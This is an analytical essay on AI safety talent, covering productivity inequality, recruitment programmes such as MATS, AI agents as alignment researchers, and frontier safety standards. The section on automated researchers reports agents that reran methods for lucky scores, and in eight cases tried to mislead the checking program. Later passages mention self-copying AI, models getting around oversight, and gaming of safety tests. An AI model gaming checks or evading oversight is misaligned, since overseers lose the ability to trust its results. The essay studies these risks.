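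Their other samples bear on whether social influence is more equal. Among 3,313 Grammy nominees, a bell curve would predict five with more than ten nominations, but there were 64. It would also predict that at most 13 members of the US House of Representatives had served more than 13 terms, but 173 had. Success outside research can thus be heavy-tailed too. Still, 11 of the 12 samples that fitted the bell curve better consisted of politicians, which slightly supports the 2022 graph. This support is weak because many of the political samples recorded only how long current members had served, and because winning elections is different from persuading a government to regulate AI.

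### Ability, luck and position

An unequal record doesn't show that the people at the top are unusually able, because equally able people can end up far apart if early success brings the money, assistants and attention that make later success easier. In that case, many people might do as well if they had the same position. But the inequality could also come from modest differences in several skills that multiply together. Someone who is 1.5 times as good as a colleague at each of ten necessary steps would produce about 58 times as much, and a recruiter would then need to find that particular person.

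Separating the two requires a measure of ability from before people's careers begin. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, used scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. They followed the careers of all 4,710 people whose last Olympiad was between 1981 and 2000. After allowing for country and year, they found that each extra point, out of a possible 42, was associated with about 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.3% more citations. A 20-point gap compounds to roughly 1.7 times as many publications and 2.3 times as many citations. Scores on the hardest problems predicted later achievement best.

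The differences were much larger for exceptional achievements. Agarwal and Gaule found that gold medallists who went on to a doctorate in mathematics were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as everyone with a mathematics doctorate from a top-ten university. This ratio measures the chance of winning a very rare prize, not the size of a contribution, so it does not directly support the 50-to-100-times claim. Only about 0.2% of the Olympiad participants, or around ten people, won a Fields Medal. When a prize goes to so few, a moderate advantage in ability can greatly increase the chance of winning it.

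A medal might also help a career by itself, for example by getting its holder into a better university. Agarwal and Gaule (2020) examined this possibility in their *Online Appendix* by comparing participants who narrowly won a medal with those who narrowly missed one. An early draft of the study, Gaulé (2018), concluded that the link between scores and later work reflects talent rather than early success leading to later success. The two economists used "talent" to mean a teenager's capacity to solve problems, whether innate or gained through practice.

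Circumstances still made a large difference. Participants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics. Worse universities or better-paid work elsewhere might explain this, though some of these participants may have trained harder for the contest and had less mathematical ability than their scores suggested. *Star Performers in Twenty-First Century Organizations* (Aguinis and O'Boyle, 2014) attributes the emergence of stars to changes in how people work, so the same person might stand out much more in one setting than in another.

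### What happens when the best people leave

One way to learn what a field gains from a particular star researcher is to study fields that suddenly lost theirs. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists for being Jewish or politically unwelcome, so universities lost them for reasons unrelated to how research was going. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2009) used these dismissals to study how losing colleagues affects the scientists who stay, with data on all physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938.

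Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, then compared the dismissals with the damage from Allied bombing. A 10% loss of human capital reduced scientific output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower in the long run. A 10% loss of physical capital, such as buildings, reduced it by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect did not last. Losing star scientists was especially harmful. But research now depends much more on expensive equipment. Alignment research on large AI models needs a lot of computing power, and a brilliant researcher without access to the models may achieve little.

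*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found a different pattern in modern biology and medicine. It covers 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compares 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. After a scientist's death, articles in the subfield by former collaborators fell by about 21%, while articles by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The total, excluding the scientist's own articles, rose by about 5%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

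The additional articles came largely from people outside the subfield, who brought in different ideas. These articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had blocked newcomers by controlling grants or journals. They concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

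The German and American results can both be right. A university that loses its best physicist may suffer for decades even if physicists elsewhere make the same discoveries. The American study is more relevant to AI safety, where the loss to the whole field is what matters. It suggests that part of a star's apparent contribution displaces work that other people would have done.

The value of a discovery also depends on how soon someone else would have made it. If an exceptional researcher finds an alignment method two years before anyone else would have, their contribution is to make it available two years earlier. That could still decide the outcome if dangerous AI arrived during those two years. Exceptional speed is therefore more valuable when time is short, even if no researcher is irreplaceable in the long run.

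### Science as a strong-link problem

Even if ability explains most of the inequality, ordinary research might still be useful. People who call science a "strong-link problem" deny that ordinary research matters much. They argue that a field's progress depends on its best work and hardly at all on its worst, as under the best-shot rule, because scientists can ignore forgettable papers and can all use an important discovery for as long as the field exists. On this view, a field should accept a lot of bad research to get a little more excellent research. Azoulay and colleagues cite a similar view from 1972, that only a tiny minority of scientists advance science through their published research.

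Heavy tails make this argument stronger. Suppose a field grows from 300 to 600 people, the distribution of quality stays the same, and only the best contribution counts. That contribution would typically be about 3% better under the normal distribution in the table, about 38% better under the lognormal distribution with σ = 1.5, and about 41% better under the Pareto distribution with α = 2. This is a good reason to recruit many people, particularly if nobody can recognise the best in advance.

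Bad work can also do more harm in alignment than the argument assumes. A flawed alignment method that looks convincing could lead a company to release a dangerous system, while a flawed proof in an obscure journal only wastes a few readers' time. The people who check methods protect the field against its worst work, which makes this part of alignment closer to a weakest-link problem.

The best researchers' work may also depend on other people's. A theorist's idea for detecting deception is of little use until somebody builds the software, runs the experiments and finds the cases where it fails. Azoulay and colleagues note that the growth of knowledge has forced life scientists to specialise and rely more on collaboration. O'Boyle and Aguinis were impressed by how much top performers produce, but still wanted research on how other workers help them and whether weaker colleagues slow them down.

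Counting publications can't settle the matter either. In O'Boyle and Aguinis's data, 90% of the output came from authors outside the top 1%. A supporter of the strong-link argument would reply that science could have done without most of that output. Testing this would require tracing which later discoveries relied on it, and a count of articles per author doesn't include that information.

### From citations to alignment

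Citations are a reasonable guide to value in an old field, where thousands of people have had decades to find out which results hold up. Alignment is young, and its researchers still disagree about what the problem is, so one group's most cited paper may seem irrelevant to another. Citation counts and expert surveys would both partly measure which group is largest. The claim that some alignment researchers are 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median is therefore a judgement about whose approach is right as well as who is most able.

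The Olympiad results may also apply less well to alignment than to mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule note that contest problems have known solutions and that participants must solve them quickly and alone, while mathematical research also involves forming concepts and hypotheses. Alignment researchers have to do even more of this, because they often need to decide what would count as a solution. Skill at solving hard problems probably still helps, but there is less reason to expect it to separate the best researchers from the rest. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to sciences with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. Some theoretical alignment research resembles pure mathematics, while experiments on large models look more like laboratory science.

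It is hard to say whether contributions to alignment are more or less unequal than contributions to other fields. The field is young enough that one person can still start a whole line of research, which makes very large contributions possible. But much current work consists of experiments by teams with access to the same models and computing power, which may narrow the differences between researchers. Comparing the best researchers with the median would also be misleading if the typical alignment paper has no effect on whether AI systems are safe, because the best would then be infinitely better than the median even if they had achieved very little.

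O'Boyle and Aguinis found much more inequality between researchers than a bell curve would predict in all 54 academic fields they examined, so it seems safe to assume the same of AI safety. It doesn't seem safe to assume an exact ratio, because the top 1% of a field of 300 people is only three researchers, and a change of opinion about one of them could change the estimate a lot.

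## Finding, attracting and employing exceptional researchers

Suppose a few people, most of them now working in other fields, could each do as much for alignment as dozens of ordinary researchers. Someone has to recognise them, persuade them to change fields, pay, train and supervise them, and judge whether their work is any good. If each of these six steps independently worked 70% of the time, only about 12% of these people would contribute a result that anyone used.

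### Recognising talent

Yudkowsky set out the pessimistic case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In point 38 he wrote that the field of AI safety was making no real progress and could not recognise progress if it happened. He thought the field had attracted people who choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, because those lead to papers and funding. If so, spending a billion dollars on the field would produce mostly noise and drown out what little progress others were making.

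Point 39 gives a reason to doubt that persuasion will bring in exceptional researchers. Yudkowsky had worked out the dangers unprompted, and he found it hard to feel hopeful about people who noticed them only after hearing somebody else's argument. He did not know how to teach people to notice such dangers on their own. If he is right, a recruitment campaign will mostly bring in people who lack what the field needs. But whether people notice a problem unprompted also depends on what they happen to be thinking about. A mathematician who spent the 2000s on number theory had little reason to think about AI, so their failure to notice the dangers then is weak evidence about what they could do now.

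Larsen and colleagues were more optimistic. They thought it was relatively easy to tell which junior researchers are in the top 10–20%, and that once someone has spent 6 to 12 months trying to solve alignment, it is often clear whether they have a reasonable chance of being among the very best. But they found it extremely hard to predict who within the top 10% would reach that level, because researchers in this field get so little feedback on whether they are right.

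Being able to recognize exceptional researchers even roughly is valuable. Under a lognormal distribution that roughly matches their claim about the best researchers, the top 10% average 18 times the median, compared with about 3 times for all researchers and 63 times for the top 1%. A recruiter who can identify the top 10% but can't distinguish among them therefore gets most of the way, on a logarithmic scale, from an average hire to an exceptional one. A recruiter who can identify the top 1% would still do more than three times better.

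Some recent evidence on recognising exceptional researchers comes from MATS, the training programme whose typical participant Larsen and colleagues had in mind. An unsigned working analysis of MATS selection data (2026) covers five cohorts. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers. In three cohorts, scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but barely correlated with mentors' ratings of fellows during the programme. This may be partly because most of those admitted had done well on the test, so their scores varied too little to show a strong correlation.

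Other information in the applications predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better. In three cohorts of 55 to 67 people, everything in the application together accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings. One part of the analysis, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, concludes that selectors can at best hope to spot people unlikely to succeed, and that ranking applicants within the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

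A figure of 26% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Suppose applications and true ability have this correlation and both follow a bell curve. Among 2,200 applicants, 22 are in the top 1% for ability. A programme that gives its 120 places to the best applications will admit about 8 of those 22. If the correlation were 0.7, it would admit about 14. The true correlation may be closer to 0.7, because the ratings cover only people who passed the selection, and they differed less than the whole pool. However, a mentor's impression after a few months is an uncertain guide to what someone will eventually contribute.

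AI safety isn't unusual in this respect. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied programmes that train doctors to be researchers. Nothing they measured about applicants predicted how well people did in the programme or how much research they did later, even when they compared only the top and bottom fifths. International Mathematical Olympiad scores predicted later success better, but that contest is designed to measure one skill very precisely, and alignment has no such contest.

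### Paying famous scientists to try

In point 40 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues against trying to get around the problem by recruiting proven "geniuses" from fields where everyone can quickly see which results are good. They may do less well in a field without that feedback. They also chose a field where their talent would be visible, which may not have been the field that most needed it, and they probably lack the particular ability he is looking for because it is rare. He concludes that paying them $5 million each would not produce great alignment work, because they would not know where the real difficulties are, and neither they nor the funders could tell good work from bad.

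He did concede that very talented people are more likely than a random person to make an important contribution if they are genuinely interested and have done the reading, especially if they are still in their twenties.

One reason to try anyway is that few capable people have ever worked on the problem. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, points out that most smart people are outside AI safety. He adds that if the field lacks good ideas, it should pay for many attempts and expect most to fail. Suppose a funder pays 20 leading mathematicians and scientists $5 million each, and each has an independent 2% chance of an important advance. For $100 million, the funder gets a 33% chance of at least one advance.

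Yudkowsky would dispute both the 2% and the assumption that the chances are independent. If all 20 misunderstand the problem in the same way, they will all fail. A funder could reduce this risk by first paying them to spend six months or a year alongside alignment researchers who disagree with one another, then continuing to fund only those who look promising. This requires the funder to recognize promising researchers at least roughly, which Larsen and colleagues thought possible.

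Part of *AGI Ruin* even supports trying to recruit exceptional researchers. In point 43, Yudkowsky describes a world that survives, where half the people who would have gone into string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. He therefore seems to think that people of this kind could do the work if they started early enough and in a healthier field. He objects mainly to hiring them late, one at a time, with nobody able to judge the results.

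Famous mathematicians might also do best on alignment questions that a proof or an experiment can settle, since those resemble the work that made them famous. But someone has to turn vague worries about AI into such precise questions, and alignment researchers who can do this may be as scarce as the mathematicians who can then answer them.

### Prizes and grants

A funder who can't predict who will do good work can promise to pay for it afterwards. Yudkowsky had more hope for this, though not significant hope. He suggested credibly promising large rewards to anyone who produces good work, and keeping this separate from funding people who might produce some later.

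A prize removes the need to identify talented people in advance, but somebody still has to recognise good work, which is easier with hindsight. A panel that waits five years can see whether other researchers built on a method and whether it still worked on stronger models. But if dangerous AI may arrive within those five years, the panel's verdict may come too late to guide anyone, and researchers may doubt that they will ever be paid.

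Prizes also leave researchers with the financial risk. Someone with a 5% chance of winning $5 million can expect $250,000 on average, but 19 times out of 20 they will get nothing after paying their own rent and computing costs. An established professor with a salary can afford that risk, but a 24-year-old who needs a thousand hours on expensive chips usually can't. For young researchers and for experiments on large models, grants seem better, even though funders will waste many of them. Funding can also combine the two approaches. For example, an investor could pay a researcher's costs now in return for a share of any later prize.

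Kidd favours more bounties and contests too, along with programmes that help people develop new research agendas. He is more confident than Yudkowsky that the field can tell which results are valuable.

### What training programmes offer

At the junior level, attracting people seems to be the easy part. According to Kidd, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. When the rate was about 15%, Kidd wrote that many rejected applicants were already very proficient researchers or engineers.

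The programmes pay reasonably well. The MATS figures below come from MATS and two of its announcements, *Applying to MATS* and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. The Anthropic Fellows Program figures come from Anthropic, except the stipend, which comes from the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* listing.

| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 to 12 weeks in 2026; over 80% then get another 6 to 12 months | 4 months |
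| Stipend | $19,200, plus housing and food | $3,850 a week |
| Computing power | $24,000 | About $15,000 a month |
| Participants | Over 500 since late 2021 | Over 200 since early 2025 |
| Publications | Over 215 in four years | Over 65% of fellows have published |
| Later work | 75% of pre-2026 alumni are in the field | Over 35% joined Anthropic |

The $5 million that Yudkowsky mentioned for one genius would cover stipends and computing for about 115 MATS fellows, not counting housing, staff and mentors' time. A funder who can't tell which famous scientist would succeed may do better by trying out 115 fellows.

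It is harder to tell how much of this success the programmes caused. Participants are able and keen, and many would have entered the field anyway. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Successful alumni were more likely to reply, according to the MATS analysis that reports the survey. Still, much of what respondents valued was that MATS made their ability visible to employers. That is useful where talent is hard to recognise, but it doesn't add to the talent available.

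Publication counts aren't evidence against Yudkowsky's view either, because he complained that the field rewards publishable work over important work. There was a similar dispute in the comments on Kidd's essay. Kidd said that the standard for entry to MATS had risen with every programme for four years. Habryka thought it very obvious that the typical participant had got worse over the last few cohorts, and said that half the participants could hardly explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence.

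Mentors' ratings support neither claim. According to the MATS analysis, their average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. But the mentors changed, and so did what they were looking for. Kidd accepted that more of them now care mainly about how well a fellow can carry out machine-learning research, and he thinks this is good. Habryka places little value on more of this skill. Kidd and Habryka were therefore arguing largely about what talent is, which better selection would not settle.

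Habryka also argued that exceptional researchers might be harder to recognise in a popular field. People who think they deserve a place will learn to look like the people who get one, and some will press the field to lower its standards. Kidd replied that he had felt little such pressure from rejected applicants, and that programmes can set a high bar at each stage. His experience is some evidence, but he would have no way of noticing applicants who had learned to look promising.

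Money can also draw people into the wrong work. Habryka described industry machine-learning research jobs as among the most prestigious and highly paid in the world, and thought this pushed MATS towards training people for them. The concern for the time-and-talent view is that a developer can outbid everyone else for the few people who might make a breakthrough, and then decide what they work on.

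### Mentors, managers and founders

AI safety seems to be shorter of people who can lead and mentor others than of newly trained researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on the subject, concludes that technical research has plenty of young people but lacks senior researchers who could mentor them. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers had the most trouble finding people who care deeply about the risks and can lead work without supervision.

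Job advertisements are consistent with this. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open positions at eight safety organisations on 17 June. Only 6% were open to people starting their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. The count is one person's work and omits the many posts that organisations fill without advertising, so it gives only a rough idea of what they need.

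A shortage of mentors is hard to fix quickly. Kidd explained that researchers take a long time to train, that many drop out, and that they often need an apprenticeship because experienced people can't write down everything they know. Today's shortage will therefore limit the number of mentors several years from now.

Kidd thinks the field also lacks people who found and build organisations. Applications from would-be MATS fellows were growing by 80% a year and applications from would-be mentors by 120%, but the number of researchers working in the field was growing by only 25%. At that rate the field would be about six times as large after eight years. Kidd also considers 10- to 100-fold growth over the same period, which would require 33% to 78% a year. He admits to a conflict of interest, since he is a founder himself.

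Plenty of people want to mentor. Applications have grown, and MATS accepted only 27% of applicants for winter 2026. The field must therefore be short of mentors who are good enough, or of the staff and money to use more of them. A better-run programme could fix a shortage of staff and money, but it couldn't fix a shortage of good mentors.

Founders seem rare. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, mentors judged that 77% of 56 participants could write a first-author paper for a top conference and 41% could get an offer from a company's safety team, but only 16% could found a new research organisation. Kidd attributes this partly to incentives, since within AI safety research usually brings higher status and better pay than starting an organisation. He also thinks that people who worry about AI tend to be cautious and sceptical, unlike typical founders.

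Habryka also wanted many more people to start organisations, but he found Kidd's arguments for it weak. He thought anyone who only wants to employ more safety researchers can send them to large organisations such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can take in a great many, though he thought the consequences would often be bad. He wanted organisations led by people who understand the problem deeply and have shown it in writing. He thought MATS's biggest weakness was that almost none of its staff are great researchers, which makes it harder for them to steer the programme. Kidd agreed that founders of research organisations should often lead research themselves, but he didn't think everyone who builds the field has to.

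If Habryka is right, a shortage of managers is partly a shortage of exceptional researchers, who would have to leave their own research to fill the posts. Kidd thinks people with different strengths can fill many of them, which seems more plausible for housing, recruitment, finance and day-to-day supervision than for deciding which research agendas to back.

Both accounts weaken the idea that a field can concentrate on brilliant researchers and neglect everything else. A manager who makes ten median researchers 10% more productive adds one median researcher's work. A manager who does the same for a single researcher who is 63 times as productive as the median adds more than six. The more unequal researchers are, the more it is worth paying someone to organise the best ones' computing, hiring and administration. Supporters of the time-and-talent view can accept this, since Karnofsky's description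 of it includes supporting brilliant people as well as finding them. But in practice their plan then needs many people who are good at running things.

The leaders of safety organisations seem to want such a mixture. 80,000 Hours asked 38 of them how people could prepare for a job (*Survey results*, 2025). The programmes they named most often were, in order, BlueDot's courses, the Talos Fellowship (which trains people for AI policy) and MATS.

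### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI systems may change which human abilities are scarce. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, could find ways to correct ten known faults in language models. The faults included deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

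For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. A separate program rejected methods that used the test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count either.

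Each fault had three to five safety tests. A method's score on each test was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closed. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any one of them is zero. A method that closed half the gap on three tests but none of it on a fourth therefore scored zero, where an ordinary average would have given it 37.5%. The agents steadily improved their scores on all ten faults. For each fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen.

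Chen and colleagues compared AI methods with 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten faults. The researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, had each published on at least one of the faults, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On three of them, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities.

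The agents were also cheap, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips. Five of them working for 6.4 hours cost about $130. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for an idea.

Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The best AI score was also the highest of roughly 150, which makes it look better than it is. If only luck separated the methods' scores, the best of 150 would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, while the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas for each fault, would be only about one above. The 28 researchers also may not have been the strongest in the field, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the agents compare with exceptional people.

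Another result is more worrying for ordinary researchers. Chen and colleagues' agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. But the agents still depended on earlier human work. Of their methods for correcting the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98% built on an approach published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review, the agents' score for correcting this tendency fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this was a single run.

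A month earlier, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (July 2026) reported a very different result with the same model. They gave an agent the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments, to write a paper on each question. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any submission.

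The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible hypotheses, much like those of the human researchers, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Automated reviewers had warned them about many of the weaknesses that human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, although they needed a new approach.

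Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures were probably not specific to one model or set of tools. But two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach. Both studies also used models that have since been surpassed, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat theirs with newer ones.

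Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in one study and failed in the other, so the task probably explains most of the difference. Chen and colleagues gave the agents a score to improve, while Kirgis and colleagues asked them to decide what evidence would answer a question and to notice when an approach had failed. Larsen and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2022 between the typical trainee, who can demonstrate a known worry in a real system, and the rare person who can create a new research agenda. As of mid-2026, AI was much closer to replacing the typical trainee than the rare person.

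That makes good judgement more valuable for the time being. Suppose a researcher spends 20 days of a project choosing questions and judging results, and 80 days carrying out the work. If AI did those 80 days of work instantly and for free, the researcher could finish five projects in the time one used to take. Each day of judgement, good or bad, would then direct five times as much research.

Bad judgement could be hard to notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that both humans and AI systems miss, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be wrongly confident that the next model was safe. Yudkowsky already complains that the field can't recognise progress, and automation would give it far more work to judge. Deliberate cheating adds to the difficulty. Chen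 and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 methods. Mostly, agents reran the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the program that checked their proposals. None of the methods that the study reported as successes involved cheating, but its agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The faults in that study already had public tests because people had discovered them and worked out how to measure them. A recruit who can do the same for a fault nobody has described would give the agents something new to work on. But the recruit must be ready in time, and if Kidd is right about how long it takes to produce a researcher, a short deadline favours experienced researchers over students who are just starting.

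## Standards, testing and security

Experienced researchers can't use extra time if a company releases a dangerous model before they finish, or if somebody steals one. Karnofsky's fullest account of how to reduce AI risk, from 2023, therefore lists four kinds of work: alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful and careful AI companies, and information security. He called the list a "playbook" rather than a plan. He thought people need a plan when they will fail by default and several things have to go right. The moves in a playbook can each help, so people can try many of them and do more of whatever works.

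### Small improvements and large successes

Karnofsky claimed that a small improvement in any of the four areas would noticeably improve humanity's chances, and that a large enough success in one could put humanity in a very good position even if the others were going badly.

| Activity | A small improvement | A large success |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Models have fewer chances to win rewards by deception | A cheap method works even on systems far beyond human ability |
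| Standards and monitoring | Companies pay a price for releasing models they can't show to be safe | Governments turn company standards into law and enforce them abroad |
| A successful, careful company | It pays for alignment work and sets practices that rivals copy | It gains a lead of several months and spends it on automated safety research |
| Information security | Stealing a powerful model becomes slow and unreliable | A closed environment holds even misaligned AI well beyond human ability |

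Under the second claim, the four activities are backups for one another. If each had an independent 10% chance of success, and any one success were enough to prevent catastrophe, the chance of preventing it would be 34%. Doubling one activity's chance would raise this to 42%. If all four had to succeed, the chance would be one in 10,000, and the same doubling would raise it to two in 10,000.

Karnofsky admitted that the second claim hardly applies to security. He called the closed environment in the last row of the table "somewhat far-fetched".

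The claim is true of standards only in a limited sense. In Karnofsky's best case, building dangerous AI remains possible but becomes difficult and risky, which slows everyone down and draws much more money into alignment research. If that research still achieved little, he hoped that AI with limited abilities would at least become competitive. Even very successful standards would therefore mostly delay dangerous AI.

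He quoted a comment by the researcher Carl Shulman that helps to estimate how much time rules can buy. Effective computing power for AI grows at least fourfold a year, so a developer who evades the rules with a sixteenth of the resources can pose the same danger one or two years later. At exactly fourfold growth, a developer with a fraction f of the resources is log(1/f) ÷ log 4 years behind. That gives two years for a sixteenth and three for a sixty-fourth, so each extra year requires rules that cut evaders' resources by another factor of four. Rules that only halve them gain six months. Shulman contrasted this with the campaigns against nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which more than halved adoption, and the remaining users did not soon make up the difference. He still thought the delay worthwhile, because alignment might start to work in an extra 3, 6 or 12 months. That benefit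 depends on somebody doing the research.

### From a test to a duty

To set a standard for dangerous AI, someone defines a dangerous ability and designs a test for it. If a model's result is above a threshold, the developer has a duty to fulfil, and someone checks that it has done so.

Karnofsky's example was an AI that seems able to copy itself and survive on its own. A company could not release it, or train much larger models, until outside experts had tried to break into its systems and it had publicly explained why it believed the AI was aligned. He expected the first standards to be voluntary and easy to evade, but thought companies that ignored them would face bad publicity and unhappy staff. Governments might later hire the people who had developed the standards and copy their work. Karnofsky (2024) still argued that releasing imperfect practices early and improving them may be the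 best hope of reducing risk fast enough.

Voluntary standards have spread. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The policies' shared elements include thresholds for dangerous abilities, protection of model weights and limits on how companies release models.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks an AI ability if it can be measured and could plausibly cause severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new compared with what older tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to repair. Three kinds of ability qualified in 2025: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself.

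Testing starts with automated evaluations. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. If a model gets those scores, OpenAI can order slower studies with human experts. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn what an attacker could do with the model. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since better tools may later reveal more.

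Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. Some thresholds may come late. One sign of the Critical level in AI research is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. By then, the acceleration that OpenAI is worried about would already be well under way. An earlier sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, is harder to define.

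Checking is the weakest step. A group of OpenAI's own leaders reviews the results and advises top management, which can reject the advice. A board committee oversees these decisions. Outside testers take part when OpenAI thinks a model deserves deeper testing and suitable testers are available.

OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more careful than the rival. These conditions keep OpenAI from dropping to the rival's level, but one reckless company could still lead others to weaken their safeguards.

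### Who can enforce the rules

Governments have begun to copy company frameworks, as Karnofsky hoped. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to match California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the European Union's AI Act. The American government has also introduced two voluntary schemes, an executive order on AI models with advanced cyber abilities and an accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes the executive order.

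| Rules | What triggers a duty | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's own test results | Its leaders and board, sometimes with outside testers | None outside the company |
| California's act | Computing power used in training, with more duties for companies above $500 million in revenue | State officials, using published documents and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation, if the attorney general sues |
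| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Mainly computing power used in training | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US executive order | A classified test of cyber abilities | The National Security Agency | None, since developers choose to take part |
| White House accord | Signing it | Outside auditors and company boards | None in law |

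California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes their voluntary promises enforceable in court. But each company writes its own framework and can make it weak. California's $1 million penalty also matters little to a large developer, whereas a company with $50 billion in turnover could owe $1.5 billion under the European rules.

The European rules presume that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A threshold based on computing power is easier to check than one based on ability, because nobody has to agree on what a test result means. But it becomes less accurate as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power.

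Under the executive order, the government does the testing. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before the developers release them to selected partners. Because the test is classified, developers would find it hard to tailor a model to it, but outsiders can't judge whether it is any good.

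The White House accord relies on auditors but gives no one the legal power to punish a company that ignores them. An audit could still influence customers, investors and staff if its findings became public.

Rules for released models may also miss dangers that arise before release. OpenAI says its governance framework covers released models, as well as internal use in some cases where a model might get around oversight. The Hugging Face break-in came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so whether the framework covers such a model depends on how broadly the company interprets those cases.

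States can also use their existing powers to act after harm occurs. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the break-in, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Building products to pass the test

The alignment researcher John Wentworth raised a different problem in a discussion with Thomas Larsen about buying time. If one team at an AI company publishes a set of safety tests, other employees gain publicity, and perhaps pay and promotion, when their product passes and can go on sale. They will tend to build products that pass, even if each of them is somewhat worried about catastrophe. Wentworth thought this happens in almost any organisation with more than about ten people, because managers can't follow everyone's work and reward whatever is easy to see.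 He gave the example of Google engineers who add impressive features but don't fix bugs whose harm is hard to measure.

Wentworth's classic remedy was to keep a company below ten people, so that everyone knows enough to notice when somebody games a test. Larger companies could make the tests harder to game, keep them secret, reward teams for holding back products that fail, and pay people to find new failures. He thought some gaming would get past all of these measures, but agreed that it helps somewhat if everyone knows about the problem and watches for it. Larsen added that the problem gets worse when several companies rely on the same tests, since nobody knows enough about all the companies.

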